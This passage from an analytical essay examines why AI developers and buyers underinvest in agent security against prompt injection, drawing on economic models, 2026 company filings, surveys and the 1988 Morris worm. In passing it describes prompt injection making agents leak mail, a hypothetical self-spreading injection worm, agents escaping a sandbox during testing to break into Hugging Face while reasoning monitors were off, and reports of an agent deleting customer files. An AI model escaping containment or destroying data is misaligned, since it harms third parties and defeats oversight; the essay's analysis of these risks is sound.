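Underinvestment isn't certain, so Tsoy says only that the developer "may" invest too little. Competition makes safety more valuable to the deployers, as described above, and the developer receives some of that extra value through its fees. In a very competitive industry where the developer does all the safety training, this gain can outweigh the share it loses in bargaining.

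Underinvestment by the developer does not necessarily make the product less safe. As long as the deployers do some training themselves, they make up for whatever the developer leaves out and reach the same overall level of safety. But they duplicate work, as when five travel agencies each pay to fix a fault that the developer could have fixed once.

That conclusion holds only if deployers can do the developer's job. If a chatbot gives poor legal advice, they may be able to improve it by training it on their own customers' questions. Prompt injection is harder for them to address because they usually cannot retrain a model they rent, so any work the developer leaves undone may never get done.

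### Minimum standards

Tsoy considers two kinds of safety rule, one for the finished product and one for the developer's model. A standard for the finished product changes nothing if the deployers already meet it. If they don't, they train the model further until the product complies. The developer still invests at least as much as before, because its training saves the deployers work they would otherwise have to do to comply, and it collects part of that saving in its fees.

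A standard for the developer's model makes the developer invest more, but the deployers do less in response. Up to a point, the two changes cancel out and the product is no safer, though the training costs less. A moderate standard raises the industry's total profit because it forces the developer to do work that all the deployers wanted but would not pay for. The product becomes safer only when the standard requires more from the developer than the deployers would have achieved without it.

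Neither rule ever lowers safety in this model, but either can be too strict. Deployers may stop using AI if the required training costs more than AI saves them, and the developer may leave the market.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari reach a different conclusion in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). As Tsoy describes it, their model also has a developer and a deployer, but only one of each. In it, a weak safety rule can leave the product less safe than no rule at all, broadly because the two companies have different incentives. For instance, a rule that holds one company to a low standard might let the other leave the safety work to it.

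Tsoy attributes the disagreement to modelling choices. Laufer and his colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the cost of safety rises with the square of the investment, and they do not directly model competition among deployers or bargaining over fees. Tsoy's model includes both, and the backfiring does not occur in it. The disagreement makes it hard to predict what a weak rule would do in practice. The effect seems to depend on whether the developer profits from saving its customers the trouble of complying, and real contracts may differ on that.

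Tsoy also assumes that regulators can measure safety and impose fines large enough to make everyone comply. But the measured success rate of attacks on agents varies greatly with the test, so a company could meet a standard on one set of attacks and remain vulnerable to another.

### Errors, attacks and catastrophes

Tsoy limits his model to "lower-impact errors", such as toxic replies and bad advice, whose frequency falls predictably as a developer adds training data. He excludes catastrophic risks. He also assumes that no company gains enough of an advantage from AI to drive its rivals out of the market, an assumption that may not hold in a fast-moving industry.

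Prompt injection fits only partly within these limits. Many incidents would be small, but attackers look for whatever the training missed, so a formula based on ordinary mistakes may overstate how much additional training data helps. An attacker who finds a working method can also use it on many deployers at once, whereas the accidents Tsoy describes rise in proportion to the model's use.

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so even full legal liability would give it too little reason to invest in preventing the largest losses. If the developer in the earlier example were worth only 10 million dollars, *L* in its calculation would be 10 million whether the breach did 50 million dollars of damage or 5 billion, and it would spend 532,000 dollars on security in either case.

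## Why companies launch first and secure later

In the Gordon–Loeb model, revenue lost by launching later counts as a security expense. But the cost of delaying also depends on what rivals do in the meantime, and the benefit of delaying depends on whether the company could fix the product after selling it.

### What a month of waiting buys

Suppose a developer has an agent ready to sell. Another month of testing would cut the chance of a serious incident in the first year from 10% to 4%, and would cost the developer 4 million dollars in lost profit. If an incident would cost the developer *L*, waiting pays only when

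$$(0.10 - 0.04)\,L > 4 \text{ million}, \quad \text{so} \quad L > 67 \text{ million dollars (approximately)}$$

A developer that bears a fifth of the damage would wait only if the total damage exceeded about 333 million. A second month of waiting would probably reduce the risk by less. If it cut the remaining risk in the same proportion, from 4% to 1.6%, it would pay for itself only if the developer's own loss exceeded 167 million.

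Suppose a developer could delay an agent's launch by a month for security work that would lower the chance of an incident by 6 percentage points. The delay would cost the developer 4 million dollars and users 6 million in lost benefits. An incident would do 300 million of damage, 60 million of it to the developer. Waiting would save the developer 3.6 million in expected losses, less than the 4 million it would cost, so the developer launches immediately. For everyone together, waiting would save 18 million and cost 10 million, so the developer launches too early. But if the agent were worth 20 million a month to its users, an immediate launch would be better for society as well.

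### Early entry and lock-in

A month's delay can cost much more than a month's profit, for reasons Ross Anderson gave in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Many information products become more valuable to each user as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. They are expensive to develop but cheap to copy, which gives large sellers a great advantage over small ones. They are also hard to switch from, which locks customers in. Markets for such products tend to end up with one dominant company, so entering early matters a great deal.

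Anderson cites a result from network economics on customer lock-in: the present value of a company's customers should equal the total cost to them of switching to a competitor. If switching would cost each of a million customers 50 dollars, together they are worth 50 million dollars to the company. If a month's delay lets a rival sign up a fifth of those customers first, the developer loses another 10 million, raising the cost of the delay from 4 million to 14 million. It should then wait only if an incident would cost it more than about 233 million.

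Anderson therefore considers it rational in many such markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He adds that a new platform has to attract programmers to write applications for it. Compulsory security makes their work harder, so the platform's owner has a reason to omit it and leave users to deal with security themselves.

Agents fit this account only in part. They become more useful as other companies build tools for them, and PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, argues that customers cannot easily replace Claude Code because it is so deeply embedded in their software and compliance systems. But an agent is not cheap to copy in Anderson's sense, because every task it does uses computing power. Customers also seem to switch models readily. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google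 has led the market for long, and freely downloadable models rose from 13% of text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in April 2026 to more than half in August.

If customers switch easily, being first is worth less in the long run, but a company has to keep releasing new models to retain them. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Unlike the pressure Anderson described, this pressure to release quickly doesn't end when one company wins.

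### Selling first and fixing later

A company can also release a product with known faults and repair them afterwards. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models this choice for software. Writing a patch costs about the same however many people use the program, so the cost per copy falls as the market grows. By contrast, a car maker that recalls a faulty brake has to pay to repair every car. A software company therefore has more reason than a car maker to release early with more bugs and spend on repairs later.

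In the example above, suppose the developer launches at once, keeps testing, and sends every user the improved version after a month. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, users face one month at the higher rate (0.83%) and eleven at the lower (3.67%), for a total of 4.5%, compared with 4% if the developer had waited. Delaying the launch by a month therefore reduces the risk by half a percentage point instead of six, so it pays only if an incident would cost the developer more than 800 million dollars.

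In the 2006 journal version of the model, *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. One explanation is that the monopolist undervalues an early release because it can't charge early users as much as the product is worth to them. The 2003 version adds a second company. When the two compete, the company whose product is worth more to customers always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get better repairs afterwards.

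So releasing a buggy product early isn't in itself evidence of a market failure, unless the bugs hurt people who never buy the product and so have no influence on its price.

The argument for launching first also assumes that a later patch will work. *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (2011) concludes that patching benefits society provided that patches are cheap for customers to install or for the vendor to develop. Installation is hardly a problem for most agents, because they run on the developer's servers and everyone gets the new version at once. Developing an effective patch is harder, because retraining makes prompt injection less likely to succeed but does not rule it out. A patch also cannot recover documents that an agent has already sent to a thief.

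Anderson gives another reason to doubt that repairs will catch up. He imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find, on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. The defender tests for 10 million hours and, Anderson says, finds 100,000, which leaves only a 10% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (His inputs give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes his point stronger.) The defender does much better if a single fix removes a whole class of bugs. For agents, designs such as CaMeL come closest to that, but they also reduce usefulness the most.

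### When rivals make a race less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's system works, where the "enmity" *e* measures how much a team minds losing.

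Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and a win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

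If the calculated safety level is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. When µ (the importance of skill) and *e* (the enmity between teams) both equal 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5. Five teams settle at 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. More rivals and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A larger µ makes it safer, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

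Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* is 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 6 | Five teams, µ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
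| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Adding teams reduces the danger in one case, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others. When every team's skill is public, the leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind, and the gap is usually smaller when there are more teams. Companies that sell agents are probably closest to the case where skill is public, because they publish benchmark scores and try one another's products.

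But in the model, the teams race only once, and a disaster ruins them all equally. Agent companies release products repeatedly, and an ordinary security failure hurts some customers and third parties while rivals carry on, perhaps with more business than before.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) models a race between companies over many rounds. Companies that skip safety work move faster but risk a setback or punishment. If one company can dominate the field soon, those that ignore safety tend to win, leaving society worse off. Private and public interests conflict only under some conditions. When the risk is high enough, companies choose safety for their own sake, and when it is low enough, everyone may gain from the faster pace. In longer races, companies can be more careful than is best for society.

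Competition can also reward security directly. In Tsoy's model, competing deployers invest more in safety than a cartel would, because accidents raise their own costs. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* describes two ways rivals might push a software company to fix a shared flaw faster. Customers can compare how fast each company responds and punish the slow ones. And when one company releases its patch, it reveals the flaw to attackers, so the others have to release theirs.

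Whether competition lowers safety thus depends on what a company gains by cutting corners and on who bears the loss if something goes wrong. For prompt injection, both seem to favour cutting corners, because safeguards like CaMeL slow the agent down and partly protect people other than the customer. Some of the pressure to launch early is also wasteful. If a delay only sends customers to a rival with an equally good agent, the developer loses its 4 million dollars but society loses much less.

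### The finances of 2026

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 showed how much money depends on new releases. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was 33.2 billion dollars in the nine months to September, up from 2.5 billion a year earlier. The other figures below come from the company's amended prospectus, as summarised in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

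| Item | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | 16.96 |
| Operating result, second quarter | 0.97 profit |
| Operating result, third quarter | 0.57 loss |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | 131.8 |
| Committed purchases and leases, nearly all for computing | 895.4 |
| Part of those commitments due within 12 months | 69.8 |

(The net loss was far larger, at 104 billion over nine months, but it mainly reflects an accounting charge on convertible notes and not money spent. Totals for the commitments also vary with what one counts. Yeni Şafak gives at least 417 billion for renting chips and servers, and nearly double that with cancellable and planned contracts.)

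These commitments make delay expensive. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one set of contracts, with SpaceXAI, will cost about 3.1 billion dollars a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. If a month's delay to a release cost 1% of that monthly revenue, about 57 million dollars, the threshold in the first example would rise from 67 million to about 940 million.

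However, the company could easily survive a delay. In September it held almost twice the cash it needed for payments due within a year, and the listing then brought in about 79 billion more. Public shareholders also can't force an early launch by voting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and that an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. But the founders and employees own shares too, so they would lose money if the share price fell.

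Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

None of this shows that money changed a decision about safety. Companies list risks in a prospectus because investors may sue over the ones they leave out, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, who says that long lists are common. The warnings describe what could happen, without identifying a launch that Anthropic brought forward or a test that it cut short. Better evidence would be internal records showing that a release date moved after a rival's announcement, or that safety staff asked for more time and did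 not get it. Prices are a somewhat clearer sign of rivalry. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI had made a fivefold cut in July.

Commercial pressure does not always prevail, as OpenAI's financing shows in a small way. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that when Anthropic first filed in June, analysts thought the first of the two companies to list could gain a decisive advantage, because investors might not have the appetite for both. Yet OpenAI plans to wait until 2027, and Yeni Şafak says the company wants to see how the market receives Anthropic. A company will let a competitor go first if it expects to learn enough from the result. Laboratories also paused some of their work in 2026.

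On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A promise made on such a day is weak evidence of what the company will do when waiting becomes expensive. Similarly, a risk factor is only weak evidence that the company has already given in to that pressure.

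### What waiting can teach

Besides allowing more testing, delay is valuable if it lets a company, or society, find out how dangerous a product is before committing to it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an agent is sound and will earn 30 million dollars, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw that will cost 100 million. An immediate launch is worth 4 million on average. If a month's delay costs 4 million but reveals any flaw, the company can launch only a sound agent, and waiting is worth 20 million on average. The advantage of waiting disappears if the company bears only 20 million of the damage, because an immediate launch is then also worth 20 million to the company.

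In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity but may do serious harm, and a society that learns about the harm over time. The best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster if serious harm comes to look less likely. When the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption, since there is more to lose. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt the technology too quickly.

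Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* shows that the case for delay weakens, and can turn into a case for speed, if people discover harms mainly by using the technology. In the example, a month in the laboratory that reveals nothing wastes 4 million dollars. The case for speed is stronger if the company can withdraw the product. If it could launch, notice the flaw and pull the agent after only 10 million dollars of damage, an immediate launch would be worth 22 million, slightly more than waiting.

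August and Niculescu (2013) note in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* that software producers increasingly rely on customers' error reports to find defects. Anthropic similarly admits in its prospectus, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, that some AI capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". If that is true, no delay would make a release entirely safe.

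Companies may learn little about prompt injection, however, from customers' use of an agent. A customer notices when a program crashes, but may never learn that an agent forwarded her email to an attacker. Criminals may also leave a new product alone until enough people use it, so a first year with few attacks is weak evidence that the second will be safe. A company can withdraw an agent in minutes, but it can't recover documents the agent has already leaked. Releasing the agent to a few customers, with narrow permissions, lets the company learn something from use at less risk, provided that somebody deliberately attacks the agent during the trial.

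In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to worry less about early release. They argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations need time to change how they work, and regulation and caution hold them back. If so, an early launch would do limited harm, since hospitals and power companies would not rely on the product for years.

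This is plausible for a system that an institution has to approve, but employees can also bring in an agent themselves. Anthropic told investors that people who try Claude on their own then promote it at work, and The New Republic describes this as a deliberate part of the company's sales strategy. A doctor can connect an email-reading assistant to their inbox without a hospital-wide decision. The protection that institutional caution offers therefore depends on whether buyers and their staff exercise it.

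## Why buyers and staff accept the risk

Customers could restrain a careless developer by refusing to buy its agent or by paying more for a safer one. This works only if they can tell which agent is safer and they stay worried through months in which nothing goes wrong.

### When secure and insecure agents look alike

In a 1970 paper about used cars, the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. He called the bad cars "lemons".

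Suppose half the developers selling a travel assistant have secured it well and half have not. The assistants look the same and book the same flights. The secure one costs 850 euros per customer per year to supply, and the insecure one 550. A business would value the secure assistant at 1,000 euros a year but the insecure one at 600, because it would expect to lose the other 400 to breaches.

If customers could tell secure assistants from insecure ones, they would buy the secure ones, which create a gain of 150 euros for buyer and seller to share, compared with 50 for insecure ones. If they can't tell, they will pay at most 800 euros, the average value to them of an assistant picked at random. Supplying a secure assistant costs 850, so the careful developers withdraw. Customers then realise that only insecure assistants are left and will pay no more than 600, even though they would have paid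 more for an assistant they knew was secure.

The careful developers could stay if customers believed that at least 62.5% of the assistants were secure, since 600 + 400 × 0.625 = 850. But this would not last, because a developer decides how secure its product will be, whereas Akerlof's cars are already good or bad when they reach the market. If 80% of the assistants were secure, customers would pay up to 920 euros, and any developer that dropped its safeguards would save 300 euros per customer and could still charge the same price.

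The market for agents is less bleak than this in some ways. Developers sell to the same customers year after year, so they have a reputation to lose. A careful developer can also publish its test results. If proof of security were easy to provide and customers trusted it, the most secure developer would publish first, then the next, until customers assumed that any developer that hadn't published had poor results. Certification is one way to provide such proof. But developers only partly know how secure their agents are, because results vary so much from one set of attacks to another. And a developer whose customers don't ask for test results has less reason to run the tests.

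### What developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents by 31 December 2025. It covers general-purpose products that people can use without programming skills, and that either attracted many searches or came from a large or otherwise significant company. For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, eight of them about safety, using documentation, websites, papers and demos. They did not test the agents.

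| What the developer had published | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Compliance with at least one business standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | 25 |
| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent, not just the model | 4 |
| Tests by a third party | 3 |

Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23 of the agents. The most common documents cover standards like SOC 2, which mainly concern how a company handles data and controls access to it, so they are the least useful against prompt injection. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into the system behind its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results.

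Most of the agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so a customer might assume the model's safety report also covers the agent. Staufer and colleagues warn that this can give false assurance, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on the tools, memory and permissions another company added. Safety information was scarcest where businesses are the main customers. For agents that automate office work, 66% of the safety fields were blank, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

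A blank field means the researchers found no public information. The developer may have run tests and shown the results to large customers in confidence. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some disclosure has improved since then. Anthropic, for example, published detailed attack figures for Opus 5.

The pattern only partly matches Akerlof's model, in which the good sellers leave. The largest AI companies published the most, and Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. These companies evidently see some advantage in disclosure. The index cannot show whether their agents are also more secure than the others, because an agent with no published tests may still be well protected.

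Customers can react strongly to a fault they can see. In July 2026, users found that xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, could upload the entire directory where they ran it to the company's storage. According to Willison, one user reported losing control of passwords, documents and photos this way. After an outcry, xAI disabled the uploads, promised to delete the data and published the tool's source code. A technical user can observe an upload, but a weakness to prompt injection usually stays invisible until somebody attacks.

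### How a known fault becomes normal

Customers who know about a weakness may stop worrying about it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar pattern "normalization of deviance," a phrase she coined in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members, after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA officials had repeatedly approved flights despite a known problem with these seals, as Wright (2025) recounts in *Normalization of Deviance*.

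Vaughan found that engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and had each time judged the remaining margin to be enough. The damage they had accepted once became the standard for judging the next flight. She did not find that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay of the same title by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Rehberger objects that companies let a model's output trigger serious actions as if it were reliable, although the model does not follow instructions consistently, especially under attack. Usually nothing bad happens, so developers and their customers relax, and some drop human review. In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". This relates to Willison's long-standing worry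 about whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes real economic harm.

A month later, Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, forecast a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year. The worst version he could imagine was a worm, a prompt injection that infects a programmer's computer and adds itself to the software packages the programmer publishes. He admitted that he, too, gives coding agents almost unlimited access and feels reassured each time nothing goes wrong. He also said that he makes a similar forecast every six months and that it has never come true.

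Dustycloud's *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* quotes his earlier rule never to commit code that he couldn't explain to someone else. About a year later, he wrote that he no longer reviewed every line, even in production software, because the agents had become more reliable.

Some of this relaxation is reasonable. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent has a fault that ruins one task in 1,000. After 500 tasks without trouble, that chance should fall to about 13%, and after 5,000 to about 0.2%. A long clean record is good evidence against ordinary accidents. But it is almost no evidence that the agent resists prompt injection if nobody attacked it during those tasks, and the user generally doesn't know whether anyone did. NASA's record had a similar gap, because Challenger launched on a colder morning than any shuttle before it, and cold stiffens the rubber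 seals in the boosters.

### The summer of 2026

The best-known incident of that summer supports the warning only in part. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox during a cyber-security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that OpenAI was testing its models, one of them unreleased, with safeguards reduced for the purpose. No customer had grown careless with a product, and the cause wasn't a prompt injection. (In January, Willison had also predicted that 2026 would be the year "we're finally going to solve sandboxing".)

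The lack of attention inside OpenAI looks more like what Rehberger described. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), monitors that read the models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI was not running them during the tests. Willison called the monitoring "so lax", though he thought the large number of tasks running in parallel might explain it. He also quoted the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who said the escape was "only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". If Ptacek is right, outsiders had been guessing at the quality of sandboxes they could not inspect.

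Establishing normalization of deviance would require evidence that staff had noticed earlier warning signs and become used to them, and an unwatched test is not enough to show that. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) suggests a rival explanation. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that a complex, tightly connected system will sooner or later produce even if the people running it are careful. Stricter discipline might have prevented the break-in if staff had become complacent, but if it was a normal accident, OpenAI would have needed a simpler system or one with access to less.

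In a smaller case that month, OpenAI looked into a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted customers' files. An OpenAI employee quoted by Willison said this happened most often when people ran the coding agent Codex with full access and without its sandbox or automatic review. It isn't clear whether they had drifted into working that way or had weighed the risk and accepted it.

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that the agent incidents it describes have caused no significant damage. In that respect, they are more like the earlier shuttle flights that returned safely with damaged seals than like Challenger's final launch.

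### Surveys of organisations that use AI

Several surveys suggest that many buyers deploy agents without checking them first, as one would expect if buyers had become complacent. However, most of the organisations behind these surveys have something to sell.

Three of the five surveys come from companies that sell security or AI governance products and services. Cisco, which sells security products, published the figures in Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*. Optro, which has an AI governance business, produced the survey reported in IT Brew's *AI agents continue to drive tech industry*. HackerOne, which sells security testing, produced a survey that its chief product officer cites in an opinion piece, TechRadar's *Why agentic AI is no longer a free magic tool*. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) is somewhat more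 independent, although the consulting firm Accenture collaborated on it, according to TechRadar's *Businesses are finally taking action to crack down on AI security risks*. The fifth, DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), is an official survey that the polling company Ipsos carried out for those two UK government departments.

| Survey | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
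| Cisco | Agents | Most planned to deploy them; 29% said they were prepared to secure them |
| Optro | Agents | 45% knew or suspected that deployment often happens "without formal approval or review" |
| HackerOne | AI in general | 94% had expanded their use in the past year; 66% regularly ran formal tests |
| World Economic Forum | AI tools | 64% had a process for checking security before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier |
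| DSIT and Home Office | AI in general | 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had security practices for it |

None of these results quite measures how many agents go into use unchecked. Cisco's respondents might review every agent and still feel unprepared. Optro's 45% combines people who know with people who only suspect, and neither Help Net Security nor IT Brew reports how many organisations answered. HackerOne's question leaves out companies that test a system carefully once, before launch.

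The 64% and the 24% probably differ so much largely because the surveys asked different people. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* describes the Forum's respondents as 804 senior executives, academics, and civil-society and public-sector security leaders from 92 countries. The Forum asked them whether their organisation had a set way of checking that AI tools were secure before using them, and someone responsible for security may be reluctant to say no. The UK survey covers ordinary businesses, many of them tiny, and its 24% includes firms that were only considering AI and may have had nothing to secure yet.

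The Forum's year-on-year rise suggests that organisations have become more cautious about AI tools, at least on paper. 40% said they review them periodically, not just once, but about a third had no review process. In the UK survey, only 15% of businesses had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers (48% of large businesses and 12% of the smallest). If businesses treat AI developers like other suppliers, most would never ask for the test results they need to tell a secure agent from an insecure one.

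Of the five surveys, only Optro's covered unapproved use. An employee who connects an agent to her work mailbox without permission benefits from the hours it saves, while most of the harm from a leak would fall on her employer and its clients. Even if she judges her own risk correctly, she may take a risk that her employer would have refused.

### Buyers who know the risk and accept it

Many buyers may have weighed the danger and decided that the agent is worth it. The UK survey somewhat supports that judgment. Among businesses that had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and only about one in 20 put it at £4,000 or more.

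Suppose an agent saves a small firm two hours of work a week, worth £20 an hour, or £2,000 over 50 weeks. If the agent also raises the yearly chance of a £4,000 breach by ten percentage points, the added expected loss is £400. The firm should buy the agent and, counting only its own losses, would be right to turn down any safeguard that costs more than £400 a year.

However, these costs are businesses' own estimates, and phishing was by far the most common kind of attack. An agent with access to a firm's client files could do much more damage. The government's statisticians caution that a survey of this size does not capture rare, very expensive incidents well. The figures also leave out what a breach costs the firm's clients.

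A buyer may also know that agents in general are risky, and even understand prompt injection, without knowing whether one product is ten times more vulnerable than another. The developers of most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had published no safety results that would help a buyer judge this.

It can be hard to tell a deliberate choice to accept risk from complacency. Willison understands prompt injection better than almost any buyer, and he describes both in himself. One sign of a deliberate choice is that people take more precautions when the stakes are higher. Kai, the engineer in Anthropic's account of auto mode, goes back to approving steps himself when his work affects other teams. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, although the stakes had not changed.

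Some buyers do hold back. Almost half of UK businesses said AI was not currently relevant to them, according to Wired-Gov's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, and worries about trust, cost and return on investment affected when others adopted it. When surveyed by the World Economic Forum, 39% of organisations named uncertainty about risk as an obstacle to using AI for cyber defence. Kai's employer allowed coding agents but did not want its engineers to skip the approval prompts.

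None of these figures measures how many organisations rejected a particular agent because it was insecure. Businesses that avoid AI because they see no use for it give developers no reason to improve security, and those that avoid it out of distrust give only a weak one, since a developer that made its agent safer would still have to convince them that it had.

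## Earlier cases: the Internet, Windows and connected devices

Buyers tolerated insecure computers for decades before AI agents went on sale. The Internet, Microsoft Windows and cheap connected devices all came into wide use with weaknesses that specialists had already pointed out. In each case someone eventually acted on the weaknesses, but rarely quickly, and the people who had caused them were rarely the ones who acted.

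### The Internet and the worm of 1988

Engineers working for the US Defense Department designed the Internet to join existing research networks. In *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, Clark (1988) listed seven goals in order of importance. The first was to keep communication going when parts of the network fail, and the last was to keep track of who used what. The word "security" does not appear, which Clark called somewhat odd in comments he added in 2013. He said he found it hard to reconstruct what he and his colleagues had been thinking. When he listed requirements for a new Internet around 2008, he put security first.

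Part of the explanation is that the early users mostly trusted one another. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes standards meant for free exchange within a small research community. Each university or agency looked after its own computers, on the theory that it knew best how much protection it needed. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, a network database listed about 200 host computers in 1982, and the number exceeded 60,000 by early 1989.

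Metcalfe (1973) gave the first warning long before that growth, in *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*. He told other users of the network's forerunner that people chose passwords such as their own initials, and that anyone with the right phone number could dial in without identifying themselves. Somebody had recently crashed two major computers, apparently on purpose, and two high-school students had obtained the master password of a third. Better passwords would not have fixed the flaws Bellovin later described in the Internet's basic protocols, which remain however well programmers implement the protocols. For instance, some computers recognised each other only by network address, which an attacker can forge.

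On 2 November 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. It had four ways in:

- A mail program had a debugging option that accepted commands where it should have accepted only an address.
- A program for looking up users read its input without checking the length, so an overlong message could overwrite memory and change what the program did.
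- Many passwords were easy to guess. Some sites reported that the worm's method quickly broke more than half of theirs, according to Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*.
- Users could list "trusted" machines that did not need a password, so one infected computer opened the way to its neighbours.

In the first two, as in prompt injection, text from a stranger controlled the program that read it. The fourth was a convenience feature that worked as its designers intended.

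Morris seems to have meant the worm as a harmless experiment, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until they could do no other work. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is doubtful. GAO found that someone had taken an estimate that the worm infected 10% of the machines at MIT and applied that rate to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more likely, and estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million.

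The sites bore the losses, mostly in staff time. NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its loss at 72,500 dollars and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at 100,000. A court later fined Morris 10,050 dollars. The Foundation for American Innovation cites a newspaper reader who noted the irony of software vendors blaming Morris for holes they had shipped.

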